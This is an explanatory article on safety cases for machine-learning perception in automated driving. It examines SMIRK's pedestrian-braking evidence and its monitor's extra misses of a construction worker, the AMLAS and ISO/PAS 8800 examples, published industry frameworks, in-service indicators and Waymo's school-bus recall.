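Companies rarely publish a perception safety case in full, but a Swedish research project did so for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the whole argument for its machine-learning component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, and also released the code and images. SMIRK assists a human driver and can only brake. It runs only in Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle.

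The ODD was kept very small so that the safety case could be finished. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daylight and without other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line.

SMIRK decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and the software calculates the time to collision.
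2. If that time is under four seconds, YOLOv5, a widely used detection network, looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder serves as an out-of-distribution monitor and rejects the detection if the reconstruction error for that part of the image is too large.
4. Simple rules reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes with full force.

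An alarm from SMIRK's monitor prevents braking, whereas most monitors slow the vehicle down. The developers chose this design after a hazard analysis, because a driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian but can do almost nothing if the car brakes hard for a traffic cone. However, a false alarm stops SMIRK from braking for a real pedestrian, and a driverless car would have no driver to brake instead.

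### Limits, data and results

The table gives four of SMIRK's requirements and the results on the verification data, which the developers had kept apart from training.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
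| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm of their true position, and its largest error was 12.8 cm. The first row understates the detection rate because it divides by all images, including the nearly 4% without a pedestrian. Among images with a pedestrian, the detection rate was 99.9% without the monitor and 98.0% with it.

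The last row casts doubt on Borg and colleagues' conclusion that SMIRK met every requirement. The written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but the test allowed 3%. With the monitor switched on, SMIRK passes the test but fails the requirement as written. This requirement comes closest to limiting dangerous misses, since the others count single frames.

The developers took the 93% limit from a worked example in the guidance they followed, and adapted other limits from earlier research on pedestrian detection. They did not derive the limits from an acceptable rate of crashes, so meeting them shows that SMIRK satisfies its specification but does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

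To generate the data, the developers wrote scripts that moved eight human figures across or along the road at varying speeds, angles and distances from the car. Each figure made 616 walks. Three figures went into the development data, two into an internal test set and three into the verification data. The verification figures were a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers from a company that had not built the model ran the final test. Keeping the figures separate was good practice, because a detector could otherwise have scored well by memorizing them. But the verification data contain more than 200,000 images of the same three figures, so they provide little evidence of how many other people the detector would miss.

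The mix of images in the data also affects the rate of false detections. The detector on its own produced 330 within 80 m. About half were on pyramids, one of the simple shapes used to represent unfamiliar objects. Most of the rest were on distant children whom the detector found but outlined badly. The roughly 165 false detections on pyramids came from about 5,900 images without a pedestrian, a rate of almost 3%. The reported rate of 0.21% is much lower because most of the images show a pedestrian, whereas a car on a country road usually has none in view.

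### What the monitor gained and lost

Without the monitor, SMIRK would have exceeded its limit on false detections. The monitor rejected every shape in the verification data and reduced the false detections within 80 m from 330 to 23. It also raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972, which is nine more misses for each false detection removed.

All 2,762 additional misses were within 50 m of the car, and 2,546 of them (92%) were of male pedestrians. The only man in the verification data was the construction worker. SMIRK missed him in 0.08% of images without the monitor and 3.8% with it, while its miss rate for the woman stayed at about 0.1%. The difference probably arose because his work clothes looked unlike anything in the training data, which contained people in casual and business clothes.

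An out-of-distribution detector is supposed to flag that, but here the network had recognised him correctly. The average over all three figures still met the limit, and the developers' log of erroneous behaviour lists distant children and partly hidden pedestrians but not this pattern. A real car with the same flaw would be less likely to brake for road workers.

The developers set the threshold at a reconstruction error of 0.004, at which the monitor rejected about as many samples as there were outliers, all of them cylinders, in the tuning data. The developers also made each rejection permanent, so one false alarm can stop SMIRK from braking for a person for the rest of an encounter. The monitor ignores objects less than 10 m away because it could not reliably tell cylinders from people at that range.

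Tests of the complete system did not expose the problem. The developers chose 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes for pairwise coverage, then repeated all 38 with small random changes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and never for a shape. But only four of the original 25 pedestrian scenarios included the construction worker. If the monitor wrongly rejected him at the decisive moment in 3.8% of encounters, SMIRK would still have an 86% chance of passing all four. Even if the 50 pedestrian runs were a random sample of encounters, they would show only that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 6% of encounters.

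Two of the original 25 runs ended in a collision even though SMIRK braked at the first opportunity. In one, a pedestrian 20 m away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and braking hardly reduced the car's speed. These runs counted as successes because the requirement is to brake when a collision is imminent, not to avoid every collision.

### What SMIRK's evidence would leave open on a road

The final claim is that the pedestrian-recognition component satisfies its safety requirements within the ODD. Several kinds of evidence support different parts of it.

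| Part of the claim | Evidence | What would remain unproved on a real road |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements address the hazards | A hazard workshop and formal document reviews | That meeting the limits keeps the risk acceptable |
| The data cover the ODD | Scripted variation and automated checks | Coverage of real clothing, backgrounds and light |
| The detector meets its limits | Independent tests on three unseen figures | Its miss rate with a real camera |
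| Unfamiliar objects do not cause braking | The autoencoder and tests with simple shapes | Its response to animals, road signs or shadows |
| The whole system brakes when it should | 76 simulated runs | The behaviour of real radar, brakes and processing delays |

SMIRK operates only in the Pro-SiVIC simulator, so there is no reality gap between its tests and its intended use, but there would be one if someone installed it in a car. Only scripted objects appear in the simulator, and the background hardly varies apart from moving clouds. All pedestrians have the same radar signature, and all shapes share a simpler one. Borg and colleagues expect the requirements to carry over to a real system, but they expect the work on data and deployment to change considerably. Some of them had earlier found that very similar tests could give considerably different results in two simulators.

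### AMLAS and the stop-sign detector

SMIRK's developers built their case with AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine-learning components. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method's six stages using the example of a camera-based stop-sign detector. Each stage produces documents and test results, which the developer inserts into a standard argument template.

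| Stage | What the developer does | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Derives the component's safety requirements from the vehicle's hazards | Detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 m |
| 2. Requirements | Translates them into measures a model can be tested against | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Remove signs not used in Britain, add synthetic heavy rain |
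| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models and records why one was chosen | Trade missed signs against false ones |
| 5. Verification | Has the model tested independently on unseen data | Find the density of fog at which it fails |
| 6. Deployment | Tests the model in the vehicle and records what has to remain true | Repeat the tests after compressing the model |

In the first stage, the developer decides how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver, and divides this by the number of signs it will meet over that distance. The result is the permitted probability of missing any one sign. The frame rate, the braking distance and the rules for combining frames then determine how often the detector must succeed. Paterson and colleagues describe this derivation but give no figures for the steps before the 95%.

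Like any limit on single frames, this one allows all the misses to fall on the same few signs. If a vehicle meets 100 signs per 1,000 miles and is allowed to miss one, a detector that misses five of them in every frame satisfies the 95% requirement but misses five times as many signs as permitted. The developer also needs a requirement on consecutive frames or whole encounters.

A second requirement is that the component must falsely detect a stop sign in less than 1% of frames. At ten frames a second, that still permits up to 360 false detections an hour, so the decision software has to filter out nearly all of them. The requirement is therefore safe only when combined with a claim that the decision software does so.

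The second stage replaces these requirements with a single score, mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false signs and the accuracy of the boxes drawn around detected signs. The score makes models easy to compare, but a model that misses more signs can still score well if it reports few false ones. The developer therefore has to show that every model scoring at least 0.90 also meets the original requirements.

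The third stage checks four properties of the data: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. In the example, the images were taken in Germany with a different camera of the same resolution, and too few showed heavy rain. Synthetic images fill that gap, but the safety evidence for heavy rain then depends on how realistic the added rain is. The list of conditions has six features with three or four levels each, which gives 1,728 combinations, and the developer has to obtain data for every viable one.

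In the fifth stage, the test data should contain a disproportionate number of difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. A program called DeepCert can also prove that adding fog up to a certain level will not change the classification of any image in the test set. The proof depends on the mathematical model of fog and applies only to those images. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that such proofs do not yet work for many of the large networks used in industry.

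AMLAS makes it hard to overlook a type of evidence, but it does not specify how much evidence is enough. SMIRK's developers followed all six AMLAS stages but still tested one requirement against a looser limit than the one they had written down. The York researchers say it is still an open question how to define precise requirements, justify data criteria from a safety perspective, and monitor whether the evidence stays valid.

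### The British Standards Institution's version

The British Standards Institution has published a similar example for ISO/PAS 8800, the specification on machine learning in road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) uses a traffic-sign detector with the same limits of 95% of frames, 80 m and 1.2 m of position error. The agreement between the two examples shows that AMLAS fits the specification, but because Hawkins also helped write AMLAS, it doesn't show that a second group arrived at the same method independently.

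The British example covers the boundary between the component and the vehicle in more detail. It defines the permitted input by driving conditions and by technical properties such as image size and resolution. A program that prepares the images can reject those that are too dark or noisy, or that show camera damage, and the vehicle can then enter a safe state. If the component meets its requirements for only some inputs, its developer has to report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. Under that rule, if SMIRK's developers had recognised the monitor's frequent rejection of the construction worker as a weakness, they would have had to report it.

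Such requirements also need careful review because a small difference in wording can change their meaning. AMLAS limits the probability of falsely detecting a stop sign to less than 1% per frame. Hawkins writes that the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" where none exists. He presumably means that it must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of such frames, but the sentence could also be read as allowing false detections in up to 99% of them.

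### Larger systems and company documents

SMIRK and the sign detector each perform one task, whereas Apollo is a complete driving system. Researchers who examined Apollo found that its design fulfilled 38 of 58 safety requirements, but most of those specific to machine learning were unmet. The overall score of 66% therefore does not show the weakness in the part that is hardest to assure by other means. The 38 fulfilled requirements are also limited evidence, because a design review can show that a safeguard exists but not how often it works on the road.

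Companies that operate driverless vehicles have published the structure of their safety cases but little of the perception evidence. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, released its framework in 2021. The framework divides the claim that the trucks are acceptably safe for public roads into claims that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) describes how the company considers hazards from the vehicle's architecture, driving behaviour and operation in service, and how it reviews whether the evidence for each claim is credible.

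Published safety-case frameworks let outsiders criticise the reasoning. For example, a reader can check whether a claim about detecting pedestrians is accompanied by one about needless braking. But a framework does not show how often perception misses a pedestrian at night, how often camera and lidar miss the same one, or how many simulated failures also occurred on a test track. Published crash rates do not provide this information either, because they measure the combined result of perception, planning and other drivers' reactions. An outsider can use them to judge whether the service has been safe so far, but not whether the perception argument is sound or would hold in another city.

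### Keeping the case valid

A safety case describes a particular software version under particular conditions, and both change. In the last stage of AMLAS, the developer therefore keeps a log of deployment assumptions, such as the type of camera, the computer and the mix of inputs the model will meet. In-service monitoring can test many of these if the developer turns each into an indicator, a measured quantity with a limit that reopens the argument. For the specimen pedestrian claim, the indicators might be:

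| Assumption | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Night rain makes up at most 10% of driving | Its share of hours driven each month |
| The monitor seldom stops the vehicle needlessly | Unneeded fallbacks per 1,000 hours |
| Camera and lidar rarely miss the same person | Joint misses in a regularly labelled sample |
| Perception finds pedestrians before they are 60 m away | Distance at which each pedestrian's track begins |

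The last indicator misses people whom perception never detects, because they have no track. To find these cases, the developer needs another source, such as complaints, cameras outside the vehicle or human labelling of random recordings. Event reports can also miss perception failures that don't end in a crash, such as an undetected pedestrian who steps back onto the pavement. Tesla told NHTSA that it could not uniformly identify even all crashes involving its vehicles.

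Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks whether the component meets its requirements during use, from offline monitoring, which checks whether those requirements are still the right ones. In their medical example, an AI system that helped diagnose prostate cancer could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Counting correct diagnoses would not have revealed this danger. It was discovered after hospitals began using the system, and the developers had to revise the original hazard analysis to include it.

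Each software update also needs its own safety argument. If SMIRK's developers retrained the detector and its monitor on images of the construction worker, they would have to repeat the tests on the other figures, in case retraining made those results worse. They would also need a new figure in unfamiliar clothes, because they could no longer use the construction worker to test how SMIRK responds to a figure absent from its training data.

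### Waymo and the school buses

Field data can also test the evidence that a fix works. American traffic law usually requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed one of the company's vehicles driving around a stopped bus. Waymo updated its software and filed a recall in December. By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, had reported further violations after Waymo told it about software changes. NHTSA questioned Waymo about these violations in late November and early December.

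A violation after the update shows that the problem was not solved, but not that the update had no effect. Measuring the effect requires knowing how many stopped buses the vehicles encountered before and after the update. In a hypothetical case, the vehicles illegally passed one stopped bus in 500 before the update, which was meant to reduce this to one in 5,000. Five violations in 25,000 encounters after the update would match the target, while five in 2,500 would mean no improvement. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 5,000 would take about 15,000 encounters without a violation.

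A count of violations also doesn't establish whether perception was at fault. The software may have failed to detect the lights or the stop arm, or it may have detected them and chosen the wrong action. The second kind of error apparently occurred with the floodwater that led to another Waymo recall. Waymo said that in Atlanta its vehicle had approached from an angle where the lights and the sign were not visible. That suggests a limit of perception, but the explanation covers only one encounter. A planner could also have been designed to wait beside any stopped school bus until the signals came into view.

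When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its vehicles had far fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but acknowledged that the vehicles should behave better around school buses. A fleet can have a low overall crash rate and still fail repeatedly in one situation, especially if children are seldom crossing when a vehicle passes the bus.
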